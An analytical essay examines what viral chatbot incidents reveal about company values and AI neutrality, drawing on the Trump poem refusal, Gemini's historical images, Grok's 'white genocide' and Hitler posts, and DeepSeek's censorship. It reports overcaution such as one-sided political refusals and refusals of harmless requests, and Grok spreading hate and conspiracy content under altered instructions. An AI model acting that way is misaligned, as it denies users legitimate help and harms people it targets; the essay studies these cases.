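# How single AI incidents shape public beliefs about whether AI models are neutral

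## What an AI incident is and what neutrality can mean

An AI incident is an output or action of a deployed AI system that draws public criticism. The incidents relevant to beliefs about neutrality are mostly single responses from a chatbot or image generator that people read as a sign of political or moral bias. A user posts a screenshot of the response, and millions of people may see it within days. Some take it as proof of what the company behind the model believes, and others dismiss it as a freak result. To judge between these views, readers need some knowledge of how a chatbot produces an answer and a clear sense of what "neutral" means, since people use the word in at least four ways.

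### Tay and the Trump poem

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and learned from the people who talked to it. Within hours, some users had found ways to make it post abuse, partly by using a feature that made it repeat their words. It was soon praising Hitler and insulting a game designer by name, and Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours. Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets, including a few from a second release a week later that went just as badly.

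Few people seem to have taken Tay's posts for Microsoft's opinions. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 public tweets about the bot and found two broad views of it, as a victim of nasty users and as an early sign of technology out of control. Critics who blamed Microsoft mostly faulted it for carelessly putting a bot that strangers could teach on a platform known for harassment. News coverage was less critical of the company. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) found that, of 56 news stories, 40% held Twitter users responsible and 17% held Microsoft responsible. The paper argues that journalists had largely adopted Microsoft's account, which blamed a coordinated attack.

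In early 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a Twitter user showed that the chatbot would not write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but would write one about Joe Biden's. The tweet drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) quoted both responses. ChatGPT answered the Trump request by saying that it did not produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature", while its poem about Biden described him as "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, called the result a serious concern.

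Here the critics blamed the people who made the software. Semafor distinguished between two charges that were often combined, that OpenAI staff had deliberately built in the refusals and that they had programmed ChatGPT's other answers to lean left. Its sources inside the company denied that OpenAI had ever used a rule or training to make ChatGPT avoid the subject of Trump, but they could not fully explain the refusals.

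### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published two weeks after the poem spread, describes how this learning works. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of internet text to complete sentences such as "instead of turning left, she turned ___". It picks up grammar and facts this way, along with any biases in the text.

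At this point the company chooses which text to use, and that choice may matter less than one would think. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned clearly left or right, but across all the datasets, including those for later training, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88. One would expect such a correlation if the data shaped the models' stances, but it does not establish that. The stances in the pre-training collections were also very similar, although different teams had assembled the collections. A company that trains on web text may well end up with a model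 that has a political lean nobody there chose.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which people rate sample answers and further training pushes the model towards the kinds of answer they rate highly. Some companies also have a model do part of the rating, using a list of written principles. The company's influence is easiest to see at this stage, because it hires the raters and writes their guidelines. Some of OpenAI's guidelines were specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. Fortune (2023) noted a section on "culture war" topics, with abortion and transgender rights among the examples. OpenAI now publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

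No set of guidelines covers every request, so the model has to generalise from the ratings to cases that nobody rated. Semafor's best guess is that this generalisation explains the poem incident. Raters would have marked down incendiary answers of every kind, and a great deal of online writing about Trump is incendiary, so the model may have learned to treat his name as a warning sign. If so, a decision about tone produced an unintended political result. OpenAI called such biases "bugs, not features". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but this kind of training does tend to go wrong in unintended ways.

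When someone uses the finished product, the model first receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's words. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes, for example, that Anthropic has used its system prompt to steer its models away from subjective political questions. The company chooses these instructions directly and can rewrite them at any time without retraining the model.

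The user's wording can also affect how neutral a model's answers are. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five political tones. For example, a neutral question was what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged one was why the military was not being used against an invasion. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on the neutral versions and became less objective on the charged ones, most of all when the charged wording was left-leaning. Repeating a request can also change the response. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in late 2025 in which researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and most of those that first declined to pick an answer picked one after one or two reminders. A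 company does not write its users' questions, but it does decide how much effort to put into keeping them from steering the model, and Microsoft put in too little with Tay.

A chatbot's answer depends partly on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. If "support" has a probability of 0.6 and "not support" has 0.4, on average two in five users who ask the same question will get the second answer. *The politics of AI*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, reports similar variation in ChatGPT's responses to repeated political statements. The version running on GPT-4 sometimes supported a statement on whether prosecutors should pursue shoplifters and sometimes did not. In the later Brookings test, Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built to be conservative, varied its answer on 42.5% of the questions over three attempts.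 A company sets how much randomness to allow in its chatbot's answers, but it does not choose which answer a particular user gets or which one ends up in a screenshot.

ChatGPT's refusal to write the Trump poem was repeatable. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports the same outcome from a fresh account on 31 January 2023, and so does Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, each with a differently worded refusal. This is expected when a model is very likely to refuse, because the wording varies between responses but the refusal doesn't. Brookings could still reproduce the refusal in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT wrote the poem on request. The change is equally consistent with a bug fix and an unannounced policy change.

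### Four senses of neutrality

The stated reason for the refusal AllSides received was neutrality, but critics called the same refusal biased. Both judgments rest on ordinary meanings of "neutral."

In one sense, a neutral chatbot stays out of the matter by declining to answer or offering something related and harmless. Google's Gemini did this throughout the later Brookings test, explaining that an AI has no political beliefs. Refusal is attractive because, viewed alone, it takes no side. But refusing a request about one side while answering a similar request about the other is lopsided, which was the complaint about the poem. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusal can bias a system even where each refusal looks innocent. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation goes further by counting a refusal without good reason as one of five forms of political bias, alongside belittling the user's view,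 amplifying it, voicing opinions as the model's own and covering only one side.

Neutrality can also mean giving each side its due. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens of a free society will always disagree in reasonable ways. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so somebody has to decide which questions have more than one reasonable side. Fisher and colleagues asked several models questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, expecting direct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in response to 68.8% of them. Whether that is balance or a failure to affirm human rights depends on whether one thinks those rights are open to debate.

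A third sense of neutrality is accuracy, which means the chatbot reports what the evidence supports, regardless of which party that pleases. Accuracy differs from balance when the evidence is uneven. For example, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether human activity causes climate change is accurate but one-sided. Giving equal room to denial would make the answer balanced in form, but it would mislead the reader about the state of the science.

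Finally, people may call a model neutral when both sides approve of it. This test depends only on the audience's reaction, not on the text, so a model can pass it in dubious ways. People tend to prefer models that reinforce their own opinions, so a chatbot that agreed with conservatives in one conversation and with liberals in the next might please both. Fisher and colleagues list this as a technique called reflective neutrality and note that it may cut users off from opposing views.

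One of their examples shows how a single sentence can be neutral in some senses but not in others. A user asks what share of the overall budget should go to schools, and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%. If the figure is correct, the reply is accurate, and it also avoids taking a position because it doesn't recommend a share. But it isn't balanced, because it leaves out the arguments for spending more and for spending less. It may not win approval from both sides either, since someone campaigning for a larger school budget could read the bare figure as an endorsement of current spending. A longer reply that gave both sets of arguments would be balanced, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted the chatbot to keep out of politics.

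### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and colleagues argue on both philosophical and technical grounds that no system could be completely neutral. The ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. The political middle is not neutral either, because moderation is a position that people hold and defend. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, whether neutrality depends on the answer's consequences, which cannot all be traced, or on the intention behind it, which others cannot know for sure. On the technical side, the training data and the raters introduce their own leanings, and because models draw their answers at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted reply.

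Some of these points are stronger than others. Whether silence helps the stronger side depends on the issue, and when a chatbot declines to rank two evenly matched candidates, there is no obvious stronger side to help. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower neutrality may be possible, in which political principles are justified without relying on any single idea of the good life, provided that people accept its underlying values. The point about chance seems harder to dispute, since it follows from how the software works and applies to every model that samples its answers.

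Chance alone, then, is enough to rule out a model that is neutral in every reply.

Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight techniques for approximating it. Each has drawbacks. Refusing to answer is safe and clear but doesn't help someone who needs the information. Presenting many sides informs the reader but can bury the point. Labelling an answer as slanted is honest, but the slant may still persuade. OpenAI wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like, and even those did not get a perfect score under its own rubric. This could be because perfect neutrality is impossible, but a strict rubric could explain it equally well. Either way, finding some bias in a model means little without knowing how much there is and by which standard it was measured.

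### Three views of a viral output

A viral output reveals the values of the company that made the model only if it results from something the company decided, such as a rating guideline or a system prompt, and the company wanted that result or knowingly accepted it. People have drawn conclusions about company values from the Trump poem, from the images that Google's Gemini produced in 2024 and from posts by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. An accident of the kind Semafor describes would be evidence of carelessness, perhaps of a blind spot among the staff, but not of a political aim.

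Others hold that a viral output is a poor sample of what the model does. They are right if the output rarely recurs when other people ask the same thing, or if it recurs but is unlike the model's answers to many other questions. The poem did recur when other people made the same request, so it was not a rare output. Finding out whether it was typical of the model's answers to other questions requires measuring slant, meaning a consistent lean over many questions, which can't be done with a single pair of poems.

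The remaining view is that party loyalty affects how people read a model's output more than the output itself does. Perceived bias, the lean that people believe a model has, would then depend more on the reader's politics than on the model's behaviour. To establish this, a researcher would have to show the same output to readers with different politics, or show the same readers versions with the politicians' names swapped. If the view is right, many people who were angry about the Trump refusal would not have minded a refusal to praise Biden, and many who did not mind the Trump refusal would have been angry about the Biden one.

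## The view that a viral output reveals the company's values

Critics on the right and on the left have expressed this view in nearly the same words. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quote a former Google researcher saying of Gemini that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) carried the line "Large language models are reflections of the people who program them."

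Critics on the right drew this conclusion from images that Gemini produced in February 2024, including Black Nazi soldiers and female popes. Elon Musk posted that he was glad Google had "overplayed their hand", since the images made its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all", according to The News International's *Elon Musk slams Google's Gemini as 'racist, sexist' amid AI bot wars*. That June, the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and JD Vance wrote to Google about outputs that "intentionally disregard" historical facts "to align with woke ideology", according to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024). The word "intentionally" is important because it treats the inaccuracies as deliberate. Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google's investment arm, told Block and Reingold that the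 images were "a symptom of a larger cultural phenomenon" at the company. They add that 88% of the political donations Google employees made in 2020 went to Democrats.

Critics of Musk cite his public statements and the instructions that his company xAI has given Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor, thinks chatbots like Grok reflect their creators. Fortune (2025) wrote that one update to Grok's system prompt echoed Musk's rightward shift.

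These critics have a good deal of evidence. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reports that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer to the same question then changed to "low fertility rates", a worry of Musk's.

The New York Times tested whether this was part of a pattern. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under each system prompt that xAI had used over the previous months. Under the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok did not pick a side when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media"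 after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been more violent. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

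xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and that version answered the same questions much more neutrally. Since the reporters kept the questions fixed and changed the instructions, I think the usual doubt about cause mostly falls away here.

 

The shift to the left on social issues suggests that xAI could choose a direction for Grok without controlling how each answer would respond.

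### A value, a value carried out badly, and an error

The company, or at least its owner, holds the value behind the fertility answer, and the model worked as intended. Other outputs come from an aim that the company had but carried out badly, so they lean the way it wanted but produce results it did not want. Some outputs are errors that reflect no value.

xAI supplied a good example of plain error in July 2025, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". The meme existed because an earlier version of Grok had called itself that a few days before, while praising Hitler. On that occasion xAI's own instructions were at fault. Screenshots of the two replies could look much the same, although one came from a careless web search and the other from instructions that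 somebody at xAI had written.

One way to sort viral outputs is to imagine showing them to the company's managers before release. If the managers would have approved an output, it shows a value they hold. If they would have defended the aim but rejected the result, they carried out the value badly. If they would have recognised neither the aim nor the result as theirs, the output is an error. But managers may know a fault is likely and release the product anyway, in which case they are responsible for more than an oversight, even though the result wasn't their aim.

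### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024 and suspended it for pictures of people on 22 February. Users had asked for America's Founding Fathers, popes, Vikings and German soldiers of the 1940s, and the people in the resulting pictures were mostly or entirely not white. Some users found it hard to get a picture of a white person at all.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation. He wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

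*Google's Culture of Fear*, for which Solana interviewed Google employees for the news site Pirate Wires, describes the process in more detail. According to Solana, Gemini passed a request for a picture to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. A request for an auto mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The rewritten text then went to the image generator, which checked it against safety rules on matters such as self-harm and children, drew the pictures and checked them again. None of the checks Solana lists concerned historical accuracy. Rewriting a request this way causes no inaccuracy for mechanics, who can be of any race or sex, but it produces a false picture when the subject is a German soldier in 1943.

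In Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, the journalist Casey Newton explains that companies rewrite users' requests to make up for a lack of diversity in their training data. He thought Gemini's refusal to depict white people was a bug rather than a policy.

Google did want diverse images, as Raghavan openly said in his post. It did not want images of Black Nazi soldiers, which offended people of nearly every political opinion and embarrassed the company in a market where it was trying to catch up. People who concluded from the pictures that Google cared about showing a range of people were right. Those who concluded that it wanted to rewrite history were mistaken, because Google had carried out its aim badly and the output went further than it intended.

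Conservative critics have replies to this. Solana reports that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If that is true, Google released a product with a fault it knew about. But Solana gives no example of a picture the team had seen, and a general warning about too much diversity is less specific than a warning about Nazi uniforms. The sources are anonymous, and the article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes. Quartz reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the images mostly on a lack of thorough testing, which is consistent with either account.

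Another reply is that the tuning worked in only one direction. The Daily Signal's *Google's Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers* reports that a request for racially diverse Zulu warriors produced only Black men and women. A tool that diversified everything would have varied the warriors' race, so the complaint has some force. Still, a correction would be expected to be one-sided. If the uncorrected model drew too many white people, the engineers would have tuned it to draw fewer of them and would have had no reason to change how it drew Zulus. The test shows that the tuning had a direction, which Google hardly denied, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone bore white people ill will.

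The evidence about Google's culture is weaker than it looks, at least for this purpose. Donations show how employees vote, but not how a rewriting step came to treat soldiers like mechanics. Maguire left in 2019, years before Gemini existed, and Google's investment arm called his claims about its hiring baseless. The former researcher is right that the model is "a series of decisions that humans have made", but those decisions can have a result that none of the people involved chose.

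Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thought the most generous interpretation was that Google was "scared of being criticized", which he considered just as bad. But the motive matters to anyone inferring a company's values from an output, because a company that believes in diverse images and one that fears bad press about undiverse ones might build the same rewriting step.

Some critics will find the distinction irrelevant because they also object to Google changing the request for a mechanic. They disagree with the aim itself, and that objection doesn't depend on the images of Nazi soldiers, which only add publicity.

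### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that white farmers there face a campaign of extermination. One user trying to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a reply about farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

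xAI kept reporters waiting for more than a day before it explained. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it wrote, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company said that this violated its policies and its "core values".

The cause is unusually clear, but the person responsible is unknown. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* called the culprit's identity "a real mystery", with evident sarcasm. Czopek notes that Musk was publicly promoting the white genocide claim at about that time.

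It was also the second such episode in three months. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said Musk was not involved. Even if xAI's explanations of both episodes are true, the instruction suited Musk, the company's owner, each time.

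The May case does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. Somebody wrote a political instruction on purpose, so it was not a plain error, but whether it reflected the company's values depends on who wrote it. If an employee acted alone, the output shows one person's politics and xAI's weak control over its own prompt. If the writer had authority to speak for the company, the output shows a company value that was carried out very badly, since Grok raised the subject in conversations about baseball and then told users that South African courts had called the genocide narrative "imagined". The evidence for the second possibility is circumstantial, and the replies would look the same in either case.

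### Grok and Hitler, July 2025

Two sets of instructions matter in the July case, and many accounts treat them as one. xAI published the first set, which it added over the 4 July 2025 holiday weekend and had in place by 6 July. It told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

The second set went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's statement that a software update had brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use. xAI removed lines to see whether the behaviour stopped, and blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context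 and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

On 8 July a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg posted that children who had died in a Texas flood were "future fascists". Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It recommended camps in another reply and also called itself MechaHitler.

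The three lines explain much of this. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to reinforce any leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. Telling Grok to match the tone of a thread full of antisemites amounts to telling it to be antisemitic. Musk's explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", accounts for less, because Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

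The timing gives some support to xAI's claim that the old instructions were to blame and not the new ones, since the published permission to be politically incorrect had been in place for at least a day before the worst posts began. But the Steinberg account was also a trigger, and the two sets of instructions encourage the same kind of output and may have had a combined effect. Nobody outside xAI could repeat the ablation, so it remains unclear whether xAI is right.

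On either account, this was a value carried out badly. Musk had wanted for weeks to rid Grok of what he considered woke answers and to make it willing to offend. Nothing suggests that he or xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company shut it down when it did. The old lines returned by mistake, but they were xAI's own, and someone there had once thought it a good idea to tell a chatbot that it was unafraid of offending people.

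xAI's response to the scandal is better evidence of its values than Grok's posts are. The company withdrew the instruction permitting Grok to be politically incorrect, then restored a prompt containing it on 15 July, according to The Decoder. Since xAI brought the instruction back a week after the scandal, it presumably meant it.

In the same month, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject. In one case, its visible reasoning included the words "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before it answers* found no instruction to do this in the published prompt, which asked for sources "representing all parties". In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but knew that xAI had made it, so it searched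 for what the company or Musk had said. If so, the output was less damning than it looked, because the model was guessing at its maker's values and nobody had asked it to adopt them. xAI changed the prompt to stop the searches.

### DeepSeek and the rules of the Chinese state

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Users soon found that it would not discuss certain subjects. In a 2026 paper, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China.

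China's rules give reason to expect this. Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

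A match between rules and refusals could still have another cause. Chinese models might have learned from censored text, or their makers might have had less money and skill. Pan and Xu checked several explanations. If the training text were responsible, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. If weaker technology were responsible, Chinese models should also do badly on harmless questions, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures, refused only 10% of the time, though its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish causation, but it does make compliance with the rules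 the most likely main cause.

Part of the censorship seems to be in DeepSeek's service and part in the models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own servers and sometimes got only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which looks like the result of a filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models and found that it diverged on Chinese topics but not on American ones, while a copy of R1 on Amazon's servers diverged on neither. This would suggest that the censorship is in DeepSeek's service rather than in the model. But *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, a related DeepSeek model, on Microsoft's servers with 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and about 13% of the responses were still refusals or stock praise of China. Both findings can be right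 because they concern different models and measures, and an average comparison with other models could easily miss a modest rate of censored answers.

DeepSeek's refusals are deliberate in a way that the Nazi soldiers were not, since the rules require them. But the rules come from the state, and a company that had to obey them would behave the same way whether or not its staff believed in them. The refusals therefore reveal a policy and the company's willingness to operate under it, but not its private convictions. Even these rules can be misapplied, with results that Beijing is unlikely to want. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a slogan praising Mao Zedong is carved into the rocks nearby.

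Refusals by American models cast doubt on this view. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. A screenshot of those refusals would look a lot like one from DeepSeek. If such outputs revealed a company's values, Anthropic would have to share the Chinese government's opinion of its critics, which nobody seriously thinks. The refusals more likely reflect a general caution about breaking the law, applied where it makes no sense. One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick contained a warning that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia.

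Training data can have a similar effect without any caution. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that Chinese state media shapes models through their training text. Osmonbekov describes an experiment in which the researchers further trained an open Meta model on 6,400 news items scripted by the state. Nearly 80% of the time, the model then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than before. The researchers could not run this experiment on closed models, so they compared answers across languages. Claude Opus was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 84% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies.

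### What an outsider can find out about the cause

Because the same output can have such different causes, judging whether it reveals the company's values requires evidence from outside the screenshot. The company's own explanation is usually the most detailed evidence available, but also the most self-interested, so it is more credible when it goes against the company's interest. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias". He gave up a defence that he could have used, but his admission was about the responses, and Google continued to deny that it had intended the bias.

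Current and former employees can describe what a company leaves out of its public account, as Solana's sources did with the rewriting step. But they often have grievances, and few worked on the part that failed. A specific claim, such as the order in which the models ran, deserves more trust than a general one about culture, because other insiders could contradict it if it were wrong.

Published system prompts are the best evidence outsiders can hope for, since anyone can run the model with and without a given line. The Times used this method to connect Grok's rightward shift to xAI's instructions. The method fails if the model also receives unpublished instructions. In July 2025, the lines that xAI blamed came from a separate piece of code, so someone who studied only the published prompt could have identified the wrong cause.

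When a company releases the model itself, researchers can run it on other servers and see which behaviour persists, as they did with DeepSeek. They can also compare many models on many questions, which is how Pan and Xu narrowed down the explanations without any access to the companies. Researchers can learn more from these comparisons about a standing policy than about a single incident.

Asking a chatbot why it did something is mostly useless, because it will give a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the real one. The exception is when it repeats an instruction that somebody can check. In February 2025, for example, Grok quoted the line about Musk and Trump, and an xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had added it to the system prompt.

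A lean that comes from training is the hardest kind to explain, even for people inside the company. Brin said of Gemini in March 2024 that "we haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases", and that Google had not intended it. The former employees who spoke to Block and Reingold said they knew exactly why. Brin had more reason than they did to play down intention, and they had more reason to exaggerate it, but his account better fits what happened at other companies. He said that any text model, including Grok, would produce some strange answers that felt far left if people tested it deeply enough, and Grok's owner clearly did not want such answers.

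## The view that a viral output is a poor sample of the model

Someone can know why a chatbot gave an answer without knowing how often it gives similar ones. A screenshot shows one reply but none of the earlier attempts by that user or anyone else. People who hold the sampling view therefore think most viral outputs, even genuine ones, provide almost no evidence of slant.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made an early version of the argument in 2023, in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* They were criticising an academic paper that had put 62 political statements to a model and found that it sided with Democrats the vast majority of the time. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT for its opinion of the same statements, the version running on GPT-4 declined to give one in 84% of cases and answered directly in 8%. The paper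 had recorded no refusals. The researchers had tested an older model that ChatGPT did not use, and their prompt told it to choose one of four options, explain nothing and return the results as a formatted list, which hardly any ordinary user would do. Narayanan and Kapoor compared the method to tweets in which someone tricks a chatbot into saying something offensive "and then pretends to be shocked".

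Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that the result depended on whether the prompt mentioned Democrats or Republicans first. With the order reversed, the model agreed with Republicans most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor thought ChatGPT might well express liberal views to its users, but that the paper was weak evidence of this, because chatbots are so sensitive to the prompt that people can find support for whatever they already believe.

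### A worked example

Suppose an observer wants to know which of two models a company has released. The slanted model gives a certain kind of offensive answer once in 1,000 tries, and the neutral one gives it once in 1,000,000 tries.

If the observer chooses a question in advance, asks it once and gets the offensive answer, that answer is strong evidence of a slant. The slanted model was 1,000 times as likely as the other to produce it, so the odds that the model is slanted rise by a factor of 1,000. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 99.9% sure that the model is slanted.

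Viral outputs rarely come about this way. Many users try to get a chatbot to say something outrageous, and they post only the attempts that work. All the observer learns is that at least one try succeeded. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of a sighting shrinks as the search grows:

| Tries by users | Chance that the slanted model has given the answer | Chance that the neutral model has given it | Odds in favour of the slanted model from one sighting |
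|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | about 630 to 1 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | about 10 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | about 1 to 1 |

After ten million tries, the slanted model will have given the answer about 10,000 times and the neutral one about ten times. The screenshot doesn't show this difference. Both models are almost sure to have given the answer at least once, so its existence gives the observer almost no reason to change their opinion.

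The observer can recover the evidence by asking the question many times and counting the offensive answers. In 10,000 tries, the slanted model should give about ten, and the neutral model will most likely give none. If none appear, the odds favour the neutral model by about 22,000 to 1. If one appears, the odds still favour the neutral model by about 22 to 1, because the slanted model would very probably have given more. A reply that looked damning in a screenshot can therefore count in a model's favour once the observer knows how many tries it took. If two appear, the odds favour the slanted model by about 46 to 1.

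The example is simpler than real life, where some wordings are far more likely than others to get a bad answer and users copy those wordings. Some users also fake the answers. In May 2024, users widely shared screenshots of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, including some that advised people to put glue on pizza and eat one rock a day. Quartz reported that Google vice president Liz Reid acknowledged some of the screenshots were real but said there had been "a large number of faked screenshots".

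Google's *AI Overviews*, its response to the episode, reported content-policy violations on less than one in every 7 million unique queries on which a summary appeared. Google's own count covered harmful or obscene content, so it may have excluded much of the silly advice. But even at one in 7 million, a billion such queries would produce about 140 violations, enough to cause a week of bad publicity.

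### Asking again

The simplest way to check a viral output is to repeat the request. ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Trump was repeatable, since other users got it too. Brookings tried a plainer request, "Write a poem about" followed by the president's name, and got the same lopsided result, so the refusal did not depend on a request for praise.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) turns this check into a two-step procedure. The researchers ask a model the same question 30 times and record how often its most common answer appears. Then they put the question in a different setting and ask it another 30 times. One model chose the monarch every time it was asked to choose a random popular butterfly. The reworded question asked which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. A bias is deep if it survives such changes and shallow if it depends on the original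 wording. A viral output that appears in all 30 tries and survives rewording is a fair sample of how the model handles that request.

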